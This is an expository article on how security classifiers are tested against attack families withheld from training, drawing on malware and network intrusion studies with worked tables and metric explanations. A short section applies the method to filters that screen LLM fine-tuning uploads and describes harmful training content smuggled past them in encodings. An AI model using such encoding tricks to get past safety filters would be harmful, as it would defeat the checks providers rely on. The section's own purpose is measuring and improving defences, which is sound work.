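# Testing classifiers on held-out attack families, and what the tests say about unseen encodings

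## How a held-out family test works

A held-out family test measures how well a security detector catches a kind of attack that was missing from its training data. Researchers build these detectors with machine learning, training a program to tell malicious programs, network intrusions or spam from a large set of harmless examples. Once in use, the detector encounters kinds of attack that nobody had collected when training ended, and its score on new examples of familiar attacks is a poor guide to how well it will catch the new kinds. To simulate such unseen attacks, researchers remove every example of one known kind of attack from the training data, train the detector without it, and count how many of the removed examples the detector catches.

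### The terms

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, as a spam filter sorts mail into spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers first give each item a score, with higher scores for more suspicious items. A message about a lottery prize might score 0.93 and a dentist's reminder 0.04. The operator sets a threshold, and the filter treats any message that scores at or above it as spam. With a threshold of 0.80, the lottery message goes to the spam folder and the reminder goes to the inbox.

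The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of attacks that score above the threshold. A filter that stops 90 of 100 spam messages has a detection rate of 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that score above the same threshold. If the filter also stops 10 of 1,000 legitimate messages, its false-positive rate is 1%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

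AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. If spam outscores legitimate mail in 95 of 100 random pairs, the AUROC is 0.95, but the detection rate at a particular threshold can be much lower. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested network intrusion detectors, which read summary statistics of connections, on attack families absent from training. One detector had an AUROC of 0.949 on port scans (probes for open entry points on a machine) but caught only 10% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Most of the scans scored higher than most harmless traffic but below the threshold, which was set so that only the highest-scoring 1% of harmless traffic exceeded it. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for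 Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) fixes the detection rate instead, and reports a detector's false-positive rate when it catches 95% of an attack class.

An attack family is a group of attacks that analysts treat as one kind because they share code, tools, method or origin. For example, analysts count the many slightly different copies of WannaCry, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment, as one family. The boundaries between families are partly the researcher's choice. Zaro put password guessing against two network services into a single family, but kept flooding attacks from one machine (DoS) apart from flooding attacks from many machines (DDoS). Every detector in the study caught nearly all of the DDoS traffic when that family was withheld, plausibly because the similar DoS traffic was still in the training data. If Zaro had merged the two, the DoS traffic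 would have been withheld as well, and the study would not have produced this easy result.

An encoding, such as Morse code, rewrites content in a different form that can be decoded to recover the original. Encodings that share a decoding method and differ only in a key or a detail form an encoding family. For example, Morse code and a version that assigned the same signals to different letters would belong to the same family.

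### The procedure

Researchers usually run the test once per family, a procedure called leave-one-family-out. The steps below follow Zaro's protocol, with the false-positive rate set at 1%.

1. Group the attacks into families. Divide the harmless items into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. Remove every example of one family from the training data.
3. Train a new detector from scratch on the harmless training items and the remaining families.
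4. Score the harmless validation items and place the threshold so that 1% of them fall above it.
5. Score the removed family and record its detection rate at that threshold. Check the false-positive rate on the harmless test items.
6. Put the family back, remove the next one, and repeat from step 2 until every family has had its turn.

Retraining in step 3 takes a lot of computation, but it is unavoidable because a detector that has learned from a family keeps traces of it. *Early Stage Malware Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), an early example of the procedure, also trained a completely new model for each family it left out. The threshold in step 4 comes from harmless data alone because an operator facing a new attack has no examples of it to tune on. A researcher who adjusts the threshold until the withheld family scores well has used information that the operator would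 lack.

Zaro also ran the whole cycle five times, each with a different random sample of the training data. One detector caught 81% to 85% of the withheld port scans in two runs, but 23% to 26% in the other three.

A softer variant of the test leaves a few samples of the target family in the training data. *Phantomware* (2026) rotated through 57 malware families, leaving in five samples of the target family each time to imitate the first days of a new campaign. The detector caught all ten test samples for 34 of the families and missed between one and nine of the ten for the rest. Because it had trained on some samples of each target family, these results probably overstate how well it would detect entirely new families.

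### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 malicious programs from five families and uses the same large set of harmless programs in every run. The researcher first tests the detector on a random split, with 80% of each family's programs in the training set and 20% in the test set. The researcher then runs a leave-one-family-out test. All detection rates are measured at a false-positive rate of 1%.

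| Family | Programs | Detection rate, random split | Detection rate, family withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4,000 | 99.5% | 97% |
| Birch | 3,000 | 99.0% | 94% |
| Cedar | 2,000 | 99.0% | 88% |
| Dogwood | 800 | 97.5% | 71% |
| Elm | 200 | 95.0% | 10% |
| All programs pooled | 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| Plain mean of the five families | | 98.0% | 72.0% |

On the random split, the detector catches 1,980 of 2,000 test programs. It does well even on Elm, because the training set includes 160 Elm programs and the 40 in the test set resemble them. When Elm is withheld, the detector trains on only the other four families. Elm works differently from all of them, so the detector misses 180 of the 200 Elm programs.

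The pooled score on the random test set could hardly have revealed a failure on Elm, because Elm supplies only 2% of the programs. A detector that missed every Elm program there would still score 97.1%. Pooling also hides the problem in the last column, where the large and easy families raise the figure to 90.5%. The plain mean, which counts each family once, is 72%. Both averages are correct, but they estimate different things. The pooled figure estimates performance on the next attack if new families arrive in the same proportions as the old programs, while the plain mean estimates performance on the next family if it resembles these five. The Elm row shows how bad performance can get on a single family.

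Real results show the same pattern, though the evidence is often untidy. In *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution*, Iqbal, Asif and colleagues (2026) report 94.1% accuracy on a random split. In their test on 16 withheld ransomware families, detection ranges from 27.6% to 63.8%, with an unweighted mean of 43.7% and a pooled rate of 55.1%. The size of the drop is somewhat suspect because the two results can't come from matched runs. The withheld families total 22,258 samples, but the dataset they describe contains only 8,013 ransomware samples.

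Withholding a single family takes less work than withholding several in turn, but it shows much less. *Neurlux* (2019) removed one family from the training data of a detector that reads records of what a program does when it runs. The detector still caught all 346 of that family's samples. That family may have been unusually easy to detect, and a test on one family can't show whether it was.

### Other ways to split the data

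The way data is split into training and test sets determines what is new to the detector and what is familiar. Researchers who report a score on "unseen" attacks may mean any of the following.

| Split | What is new in the test set | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual examples | Families, period, source of the data |
| Leave-one-family-out | One attack family | All other families, harmless items, source of the data |
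| Grouped, several families withheld | Several families at once | Harmless items, source of the data |
| Time-ordered | Whatever changed after the cut-off date | Usually the source of the data, and many families |
| Cross-dataset | Potentially everything, harmless items included | Only the general task |

A random split can be even easier than the table suggests. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes the usual practice with network data, in which researchers shuffle individual connections and so put parts of the same recorded session in both the training and test sets. The study's main protocol assigns each recording entirely to one set. This removes the overlap, but the test set can still contain new recordings of attacks that the classifier saw in training. The difficulty of a grouped split therefore depends on how the data is grouped.

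When the groups are families, a grouped split gives one result for many families from a single training run. *DEFEAT* (2026) presents a ransomware detector and reports two tests of it. Its developers acknowledge that the main test does not separate training and test data by family. The second test uses 49 samples from 24 families that were absent from training. That is more families than most leave-one-family-out studies cover, but about two samples per family is too few to draw conclusions about any one of them. Holding out 24 families also leaves the detector fewer kinds of attack to learn from than holding out one would.

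In a time-ordered split, every training example is older than every test example. This comes closest to how an operator uses a detector, but it mixes several kinds of novelty in unknown amounts: new families, new versions of old ones, and changes in harmless software or traffic. The test set may also contain no new families. Zaro used a milder version, training on the earliest 70% of each family's traffic and testing on the latest 30%, so every family appeared on both sides. Three detectors still caught between 96.2% and 99.8% of the attacks. Their false-positive rates rose from the intended 1% to about 1.5% because the later harmless traffic was slightly different.

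The cross-dataset test changes the most at once, and its results are the easiest to misread. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared splits on a single task, finding malicious "Skills", the installable packages of instructions that extend AI agents. They scored detectors by macro-F1, an average over the malicious and harmless classes in which 1 is perfect. Their best detector scored 0.932 on a random split and 0.916 when they kept structurally similar malicious Skills on the same side of the split. When they withheld entire data sources, its score fell to 0.665, mainly because of false alarms. The detector missed only 37 of the 839 malicious Skills from the withheld sources, but it flagged 340 of the 545 harmless ones because they followed conventions absent from its training data. Leave-one-family-out keeps the harmless side fixed, so a low score there points more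 directly to the missing family, but the test can't reveal false alarms on unfamiliar harmless Skills.

### Catching an attack and recognising a new family

Papers on unseen attacks often conflate two tasks. The first is to flag a member of an unseen family as malicious, which an operator needs in order to stop the attack. The second, called open-set recognition in machine learning, is to recognize that a malicious item belongs to no known family, so that analysts can study the new family. A detector can succeed at either task while failing at the other.

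Redino, Nandakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Zero Day Threat Detection Using Graph and Flow Based Security Telemetry*, used a separate autoencoder for each task. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses and rebuilds its input, and it rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly. They trained an anomaly detector only on harmless traffic, so that attacks stood out, and a novelty detector only on known attacks, so that new kinds of attack stood out. The anomaly detector was close to perfect on their data. The novelty detector recognised 92% of one withheld attack type as new, but only 29% of another, and nearly all of the combined system's errors were confusions between known and new attacks. A single score for "zero-day detection" would have hidden how much better the system was at detecting attacks than at recognising which ones were new.

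Resemblance to a known family can make a new family easier to detect as malicious but harder to recognize as new. Leveni, Mistura and colleagues (2025), in *Malware families discovery via Open-Set Recognition on Android manifest permissions*, trained a classifier to identify the family of a malicious Android app from the permissions it requests. They labelled an app "novel" whenever its highest family score fell below a threshold. Every app in their data was malicious, so a false positive was an app from a known family labelled as new, rather than a harmless app labelled as malicious. The method struggled with Alien, a newer version of the Cerberus family, because the two request much the same permissions. That similarity would help a detector that only has to label apps as malicious.

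Methods for recognising new families have a weak record when the families are small. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) argued that every family classifier should have an extra class for "not in existing families". *MOTIF* (2021), which introduced a malware collection with carefully checked family labels, tested a similar idea. It withheld 131 programs, each the only member of its family, and tested three outlier detectors on those programs mixed with 297 from the rest of the collection. One detector recognised 38% of the withheld programs, and 23% of its alarms were correct. Random alarms would have been correct more often, since the withheld programs made up 31% of the mix.

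The label "zero-day" adds to the confusion because detection papers often apply it to any unusual behaviour. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) points out that the term strictly refers to an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability. Iqbal and colleagues automatically gave this label to all their withheld samples, and they rightly warn that the resulting perfect score for the "unknown" class does not show that the system identified any new family.

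### From malware to fine-tuning data

The same kind of test could be applied to fine-tuning data filters, which are classifiers that screen training examples for harmful content. Several companies that offer large language models also offer fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a customer's own examples. According to *Surgery* (2026), the customer uploads a dataset, and the provider trains the model, hosts it, and is responsible for its safety. Providers have reason to screen uploads before training starts, because a small number of malicious examples can be enough to make a model produce harmful content, according to earlier experiments that *DataShield* (2026) cites. A filter is trained on harmful content that people have already collected, most of it in plain language, but a customer could upload the same content in an encoding. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning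 APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) groups encodings into families, much as malware analysts group programs. To test whether a filter detects harmful content in an encoding absent from its training data, a researcher can withhold one encoding family, retrain the filter, and measure detection at a fixed false-positive rate, as described above. Detecting an unknown encoding and identifying harmful content are again separate tasks, and a filter may be able to do the first but not the second.

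## Malware detectors on families they were not trained on

Malware collections can contain hundreds or thousands of named families, so a researcher can vary how many families a detector trains on and choose which ones to withhold. Both choices greatly affect the detector's score. The age of the training data also has a large effect, because malware and harmless software keep changing after training ends.

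### More training families

Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, measured how well a detector performs on new families as the number of families in its training set grows. They aimed to collect 100 programs from each of 1,000 Windows malware families through VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with dozens of antivirus products. After more than 44 million scan reports, they had 100 usable programs for only 670 families. For harmless examples, they installed many community-maintained software packages on a clean Windows machine and kept 16,611 programs.

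They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on two kinds of features. Static features, such as byte sequences, processor instructions and text strings, can be extracted without running the file. Dynamic features describe what the program does when run for up to five minutes on an isolated machine, such as which files it opens and which processes it starts. For each training set, they took 24 or 25 programs from every family, so that the set held as much malware as harmless software.

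The team then tested the models on two sets of malware that were not in the training data. One contains 18,000 programs from 1,500 families, each with fewer than 100 programs and none represented in training. The other contains 16,500 programs that the labelling software could not assign to a family because antivirus products had given them only generic names. The paper's results table has columns headed "Singletons" and "Unseen", with no indication of which set is which. "Unseen" is almost certainly the 1,500 families, since only that set has known families that are all absent from training. "Singleton" is a common term for a program without a family label. On that reading, the detection rates are as follows.

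| Features | New programs, same 670 families | Programs with no family name | 1,500 unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 95.7% | 94.3% | 81.5% |
| Dynamic | 89.2% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Both combined | 93.4% | 98.5% | 90.8% |

The middle column is weak evidence about new families, because a program without a family name may still belong to one of the 670. In the last column, the held-out family test, the static model missed 18.5% of the malware, more than four times its miss rate on families it was trained on, while the dynamic model did about as well as it had on those families. Dambra and colleagues attribute the difference to the features, because byte sequences work much like signatures of known programs, whereas a new family may still behave like an old one when it runs.

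Both outside sets contain only malware that at least 20 antivirus products flagged, so they leave out the programs that are hardest for existing tools to detect. The unseen families are also small, averaging 12 programs each, and may differ from the larger families in other ways.

The researchers repeated the test with fewer training families. These are the detection rates on the 1,500 unseen families.

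| Training families | Static features | Dynamic features |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 55.6% | 83.1% |
| 170 | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| 270 | 65.8% | 93.8% |
| 370 | 73.5% | 95.8% |
| 470 | 79.9% | 95.7% |
| 570 | 80.3% | 95.4% |
| 670 | 81.5% | 89.8% |

The static model improves at every step, but nearly all of the gain comes before 470 families, and the next 200 add only 1.6 points. The dynamic model peaks at 370 families and loses 5.6 points at the last step, though this drop could be chance because the paper reports only one figure per step. Dambra and colleagues conclude that detection of unseen families improves with the number of training families, whichever features the model uses. This holds for the static model, but it holds for the dynamic model only if one compares just the first and last figures.

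Testing only on familiar families would not have shown how poorly the static model can detect malware from new ones. On familiar families, its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, stayed between 0.958 and 0.967 as the number of families rose from 70 to 670, with 80 programs from each. With 70 families, the model scored in this range but missed 44% of malware from new families.

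It is less clear why more families help. Adding families probably also added training programs, so some of the improvement may come from the larger number of programs alone. In a second experiment, Dambra and colleagues built an unbalanced training set in which 29% of the families had only one program, copying the proportions of the *MOTIF* collection. The static model's accuracy on familiar families was still 96.0%, but its detection rate on unseen families dropped from 81.5% to 65.3%. They attribute the drop to families with too few examples, but the unbalanced set also had less than a third as much malware as the balanced one. It also had more than three harmless programs for every malicious one, which by itself makes a classifier less likely to flag a program as malicious.

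### Easy and hard families

The 1,500 unseen families in that study were the ones too small for the training set. In *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) instead selected families to set the difficulty of their tests. Security companies care about improvements as small as 0.1%, because their detectors run on hundreds of millions of machines. Academic test sets are too small to reveal such differences between detectors that already score above 99%, but a harder test widens the gaps between their scores.

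They started with 184 large families of Windows malware, each with 8,000 training programs and 2,000 test programs. They trained one detector per family, using that family's training programs and an equal number of harmless files, and tested every detector on every family. The detectors used MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The tests produced 33,856 detection rates, one for each pairing of a training family with a test family.

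Detectors trained on some families could detect many others, while those trained on other families detected almost nothing else. Some families were hard to detect whichever family the detector had trained on. The pattern was nearly the same with XGBoost, a decision-tree method that uses features designed by experts, so much of the difficulty seems to come from the families rather than from one type of detector.

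The team then searched the table for groups of families that would make an easy, medium or hard test:

1. Set a target detection rate of 0.9 for an easy test, 0.5 for a medium one or 0.25 for a hard one.
2. List every pair in which a detector trained on the first family catches the second at a rate within 0.05 of the target.
3. Draw a pair at random, and put its first family on the training side and its second on the test side. Keep the pair only if both families are new to the split and every training family, taken alone, detects every test family at close to the target rate.
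4. Continue until each side has ten families. If the search gets stuck, widen the tolerance by 0.05 and go on.

Every pair had to be close to the target, so a test could not reach medium difficulty by mixing very easy families with impossible ones. Patel and colleagues made ten splits at each level, with no family on both sides of a split, and trained four detectors on them.

| Detector | Normal split | Easy | Medium | Hard |
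|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte n-grams (short byte sequences) | 94.9% | 79.5% | 66.1% | 58.5% |
| MalConv | 91.1% | 85.9% | 63.8% | 44.7% |
| MalConvGCT (an extension of MalConv) | 93.3% | 83.4% | 61.5% | 33.5% |
| XGBoost | 99.6% | 99.1% | 90.8% | 72.8% |

The paper calls these figures accuracies, but that is doubtful for the lowest ones. It describes half of each test set as harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 50% accurate, and one with 33.5% accuracy would do worse than that. Some of the figures may be detection rates instead. The difference matters for XGBoost's 72.8%, because if that is an accuracy and false alarms were rare, the detector caught fewer than half of the malicious programs.

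Tests on unseen families can differ widely in difficulty. XGBoost made about 30 times as many errors on the hard splits as on the easy ones, although both kinds of split kept training and test families apart. Two papers could therefore report 99% and 73% on unseen families for the same detector. To interpret such a score, a reader needs a comparison, such as the score of a well-known detector on the same split.

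Even the ranking of detectors depends on which families are withheld. The byte n-gram model came last on the easy splits but second on the hard ones, while MalConvGCT fell from third to last.

Patel and colleagues also tried simpler ways of choosing training families. When they trained MalConv on the five families that had generalised best, it detected about 70% of malware on average, but the rate varied widely between families. As they extended the list to the best 35, the average fluctuated between 71% and 81%. When they trained it on the ten families that had generalised worst, it detected nearly all the malware from those ten but almost none from the rest. The number of training families is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will perform unless one also knows how similar they are to the families it will face.

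### Time-ordered tests

Neither of these studies controlled for the age of the malware. Patel and colleagues lacked the dates, and Dambra and colleagues judged that 100 programs per family were too few to divide by period. Earlier work on Android malware had already shown how much dates can matter. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that published detectors owed their near-perfect scores partly to tests that could never occur in practice. They proposed three constraints for a realistic test:

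- The split is time-ordered, for harmless apps as well as malicious ones.
- Within each test period, the malicious and harmless apps come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by functions that Android did not yet offer when the malware was written.
- The share of malware in the test set matches its share in the real world. They used 10% for Android, based on estimates that ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

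The third constraint matters because most of these papers report F1, which depends on the proportion of malware in the test set. Take a detector that catches 80% of malware and flags 2% of harmless apps. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malicious, it raises 80 correct alarms and 18 false ones, for an F1 of 0.81. If 900 of the 1,000 are malicious, the same detector raises 720 correct alarms and 2 false ones, for an F1 of 0.89. Its detection rate and false-positive rate do not depend on the mix, which is a good reason to report them instead.

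Pendlebury and colleagues applied the constraints to two well-known Android detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They compared ten-fold cross-validation, a repeated random split that ignores dates, with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the next two years. The table gives the F1 scores when the training and test sets contain the same share of malware.

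| Detector and share of malware | Cross-validation | Time-ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Drebin, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid, 10% malware | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| MaMaDroid, 90% malware | 0.97 | 0.96 |

With a realistic share of malware, the time-ordered split lowered Drebin's F1 by 33 points and MaMaDroid's by 51. With 90% malware, the same split barely lowered F1, but that is an artefact of the metric, since a program that labelled every app malicious would score 0.95 on such a test. MaMaDroid's original paper had reported its best result, an F1 of 0.99, on data that was 86% malware.

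Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, repeated the experiment on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.85 under cross-validation to 0.47 in the time-ordered test. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

A single score for four years of testing hides when the decline happened, so the *TESSERACT* teams also score each month separately and summarise the curve as the area under time (AUT). If P(k) is the detector's score in test month k and there are N months, then

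AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [P(k) + P(k + 1)]/2.

AUT for F1 is the average height of a detector's F1 curve over time, and a detector that stays perfect throughout scores 1. Drebin scored 0.61 over the first two years and 0.50 over all four. DeepDrebin, a neural network, scored 0.64 and 0.49 over the same periods, so its early lead had disappeared by the end.

Retraining recovered most of the loss. When Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all the new apps, correctly labelled, its four-year AUT rose from 0.50 to 0.79, but this required about 200,000 labels. Labelling only the 1% of each month's apps with the least certain predictions required 1,993 labels and raised the AUT to 0.63. A time-ordered test of a detector that is never updated therefore understates the performance an operator can expect from regular retraining.

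The decline was also much smaller outside Android. A Windows detector trained on the first three months of 2017 had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months, and a detector for malicious PDF files scored 0.97 over ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows malware changes more slowly because Windows itself does, and they note that ten weeks may be too short for PDF malware to change much.

### Results on newer data

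More recent collections let researchers follow the decline for longer. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. They trained four standard detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a test from the same period. LightGBM, a decision-tree method, did best on that test, and its results were as follows.

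| Test period | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 98.3% | 2.7% | 0.975 |
| 2016–2017 | 49.5% | 1.9% | 0.595 |
| 2018–2025 | 35.9% | 1.3% | 0.472 |

The detector failed almost entirely by missing malware, and its false alarms became rarer. Lowering the threshold would have caught more malware but only partly fixed the problem, because LightGBM had also become much worse at ranking malware above harmless apps. Its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.78 in the last period.

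These averages combine very different years, and detection rates in the last period had a standard deviation of 23 points. The starting figure is also slightly inflated, because the detector was tested on apps from December 2013 after training on apps from 2014. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal amounts of malware and harmless software to expose the detectors to more kinds of malware, which goes against the third *TESSERACT* constraint. This balance makes the F1 scores hard to compare with those from earlier studies, but it does not distort the detection rates in the same way.

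Combining several kinds of features may slow the decline. *McNdroid* (2026) covers the same years of Android malware and records each app's static features, its behaviour when run, and a graph of its function calls. When the gap between training and testing was long, a detector that used all three outperformed the best detector that used only one, though its performance still fell over time. Dambra and colleagues also found that the combined model did best on unseen Windows families, though only by a point.

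*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) splits its malware by date, as *TESSERACT* does, but its test programs date from January to September 2020, years before the paper appeared. It splits harmless files by software component, so that two versions of one program are never on opposite sides of the split. This removes one source of overlap, but it does not by itself ensure that the harmless and malicious files come from the same period, as *TESSERACT*'s second constraint requires.

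### What each kind of split misses

A time-ordered test may contain very few new families. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of 3.2 million files, mostly Windows programs, and a LightGBM detector trained on 52 weeks of them. The detector caught 94.5% of the malware from the following 12 weeks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Of the 303,000 malicious files in the test set, only 2,709 came from families that were absent from training and had at least ten files in the test set. Missing all 2,709 would have lowered the overall detection rate by less than one percentage point.

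Joyce and colleagues therefore tested the new families separately, against all the harmless test files. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), which is high if the detector can catch most malware while few of its alarms are false. PR AUC was 0.899 on the new families and 0.997 on the full test set, and they conclude that performance clearly degrades on new families. But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because PR AUC falls when malware is rarer, even if the detector is equally good. This test had 112 harmless files for every malicious one, while the full test set had equal numbers of each. A fairer baseline would be 2,709 files from families the detector was trained on, tested against the same harmless files.

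A family split has the opposite weakness, because it usually ignores dates. The detector may train on newer malware that borrowed its methods from the older, held-out family. Pendlebury and colleagues' results suggest how much this can raise scores. When they tested detectors on malware older than the training data, with 10% malware throughout, Drebin's F1 was 0.76 and MaMaDroid's was 0.49, compared with 0.58 and 0.32 in the realistic order.

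A family split also misses changes within known families. *AndroTruth* (2025) isolates these changes by training on older samples and testing on newer ones from the same set of families. The task was to name each sample's family, which is harder than detecting malware, and both classifiers did much worse than on a random split. The size of the drop is uncertain because one classifier's scores for the 2020 cut-off, 11.5% accuracy and an average F1 of 42.6%, are difficult to reconcile. The direction is clear enough to show that training on a family does not guarantee that a classifier will recognize its newer samples.

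These differences help explain why the same detector can look strong in one test and weak in another. *VOLTRON* (2025), which presents a graph-based Android detector, reports that MaMaDroid caught 89.1% of malware from families absent from training. In the first *TESSERACT* study, MaMaDroid's F1 fell to 0.32. The two results don't directly conflict, because the datasets and measures differ, but either one alone would give a misleading picture of how well MaMaDroid detects new malware.

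The new detector in *VOLTRON* caught 95.2% of malware from new families at a false-positive rate of 2.7%, but it caught nothing from 7 of its 54 test families. Those seven must have been small for the overall rate to be so high. Other recent work has found far lower rates, such as the 43.7% average for withheld ransomware families in *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution*. Without a common baseline, we cannot tell how much of that gap comes from the detectors and how much from the families.

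Researchers can combine the two splits by testing only on families that first appear after the training period, as Joyce and colleagues did with their 75 new families. *Phantomware* comes close for small campaigns, since its test samples are the ten most recent of each family. The combined test is closest to what an operator faces when a new family emerges, but it requires reliable dates and family labels and leaves few families to test on.

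New families are not necessarily the hardest malware to detect. Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal initially missed. Their detector's PR AUC on these files was 0.572, far below the 0.899 for new families, even though malware made up a larger share of this test. The files came from the whole collection period, including the weeks that supplied the training data, and did not have to belong to new families to be selected.

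## Intrusion detectors on attack types they were not trained on

Intrusion detectors examine network traffic rather than files. Public collections of attack traffic cover a few dozen kinds of attack at most, while malware collections cover hundreds. A researcher can therefore withhold each kind of attack from training in turn, but the average result is based on only a handful of cases.

### The 1999 contest

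The best-known early test on new attack types was KDD Cup 99, a contest held with the KDD data-mining conference in 1999. Its data came from MIT's Lincoln Labs, which simulated a US Air Force network for nine weeks and attacked it. The first seven weeks of traffic became the training data, about five million records that each summarise one connection, and the last two weeks became the test data. *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the official task description in the UCI KDD Archive, says that the training data contains 24 attack types and the test data adds 14 more. It also says that some experts believe most new attacks are variants of old ones, and that the signature of an old attack can be enough to catch its variants.

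The contest sorted attacks into four categories. Denial of service overwhelms a machine, and probing looks for its weak points. In a remote-to-local attack, an outsider gains access to a machine, and in a user-to-root attack, an ordinary user gains an administrator's powers. Elkan reported in *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* (1999) that the winning entry correctly classified 97.1% of denial-of-service records, but only 13.2% of user-to-root and 8.4% of remote-to-local records.

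Those figures mix old and new attack types. Agarwal and Joshi (2000), in *PNrule*, separated them. They had entered the contest and had shown the organisers that about 164,000 test records were mislabelled. By their count, 18,729 of the 311,029 test records belong to 17 types absent from training (they count 22 training types, not 24), and no contestant did well on them. They removed these records and published the winner's results on the rest. Subtracting their figures from Elkan's gives the winner's results on the new types alone, which neither source includes. The table counts a record as caught if the winner assigned it to any attack category.

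| Category | Known types: records | Caught | New types: records | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 223,298 | over 99.9% | 6,555 | 19.2% |
| Probing | 2,377 | 100% | 1,789 | 71.4% |
| User-to-root | 39 | 61.5% | 189 | 19.0% |
| Remote-to-local | 5,993 | 27.6% | 10,196 | 0.1% |
| All attacks | 231,707 | 98.1% | 18,729 | 13.8% |

The winner's false-positive rate was about 0.5%. It flagged only eight of the 10,196 remote-to-local records of new types. Novelty was probably not the only reason, since the winner also missed most remote-to-local attacks of known types. According to the UCI KDD Archive, these attacks usually need a single connection and sit inside the content of the packets, whereas floods and scans leave a pattern across many connections. Researchers had to design the features for suspicious content, such as the number of failed logins, by hand. The denial-of-service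 row is stronger evidence that novelty mattered, because the winner caught nearly all attacks of the types it had trained on but less than a fifth of those of new types.

One entrant did almost as well as the specialists with a very simple method, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each connection the label of the most similar training example. Only nine of the 24 entries beat it. Elkan points out that the winner's main advantage was recognising more remote-to-local attacks, and the subtraction shows that all of those it put in the right category were of known types.

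### Why new attacks are hard to learn

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave a general explanation in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning is good at finding items that resemble its examples. A detector that learns only normal traffic and reports everything else has to find items that don't resemble its examples, which works only if those examples cover nearly all the forms normal traffic can take. Sommer and Paxson called this a closed-world assumption and argued that it does not hold for networks, because traffic varies so much from hour to hour and site to site that most unusual connections are harmless.

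False alarms are also an unusually serious problem in this field. Suppose a network carries a million connections a day and 100 of them are attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector that catches every attack also produces about 10,000 false alarms, which an analyst has to sort through to find the 100 attacks. Sommer and Paxson concluded that these methods are better suited to finding variants of known attacks than to finding unknown ones.

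Their argument is mainly about detectors trained only on normal traffic. Supervised detectors, which train on both normal traffic and known attacks, have an easier task because they need to learn only what separates the two. But they catch a new attack only if it falls on the attack side of a boundary learned from other attacks. A held-out family test measures how often this happens.

### Withholding nine classes in turn

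In *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) complained that researchers were still running such tests on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of the 1999 data, when its attacks were more than twenty years old. They used UNSW-NB15 instead, a 2015 collection from an Australian test network with nine classes of attack. They call their protocol zero-shot learning, a term from image recognition for identifying classes with no training examples. In practice, it is a leave-one-family-out test on the nine attack classes.

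They ran the test with a random forest and a small neural network, using two sets of features extracted from the same recorded traffic. One is the original set of 49 features, and the other has 43 features based on NetFlow, a standard format in which network equipment summarises connections. They removed addresses, ports and timestamps from both sets, because particular machines on the test network had launched the attacks and a detector could have learned to recognise those machines.

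| Withheld class | Forest, original features | Network, original features | Forest, NetFlow | Network, NetFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 15% | 20% | 51% | 76% |
| Generic | 59% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Exploits | 94% | 90% | 59% | 81% |
| Analysis | 81% | 84% | 88% | 88% |
| Reconnaissance | 89% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Denial of service | 97% | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| Shellcode | 91% | 97% | 96% | 99% |
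| Backdoor | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Worms | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean | 80.7% | 85.5% | 87.4% | 92.5% |

Sarhan and colleagues conclude, somewhat to their surprise, that such detectors can protect against most new kinds of attack but would miss a few. The detectors did worst on Fuzzers, attacks that send a program random input to try to make it fail. With the original features, both detectors missed at least 80% of these attacks.

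Detection rates for the same recorded attacks depended heavily on the features used. NetFlow features raised the neural network's detection of Fuzzers from 20% to 76%, but cut the forest's detection of Exploits from 94% to 59%. Calling an attack class hard to detect therefore means little without naming the features and the detector.

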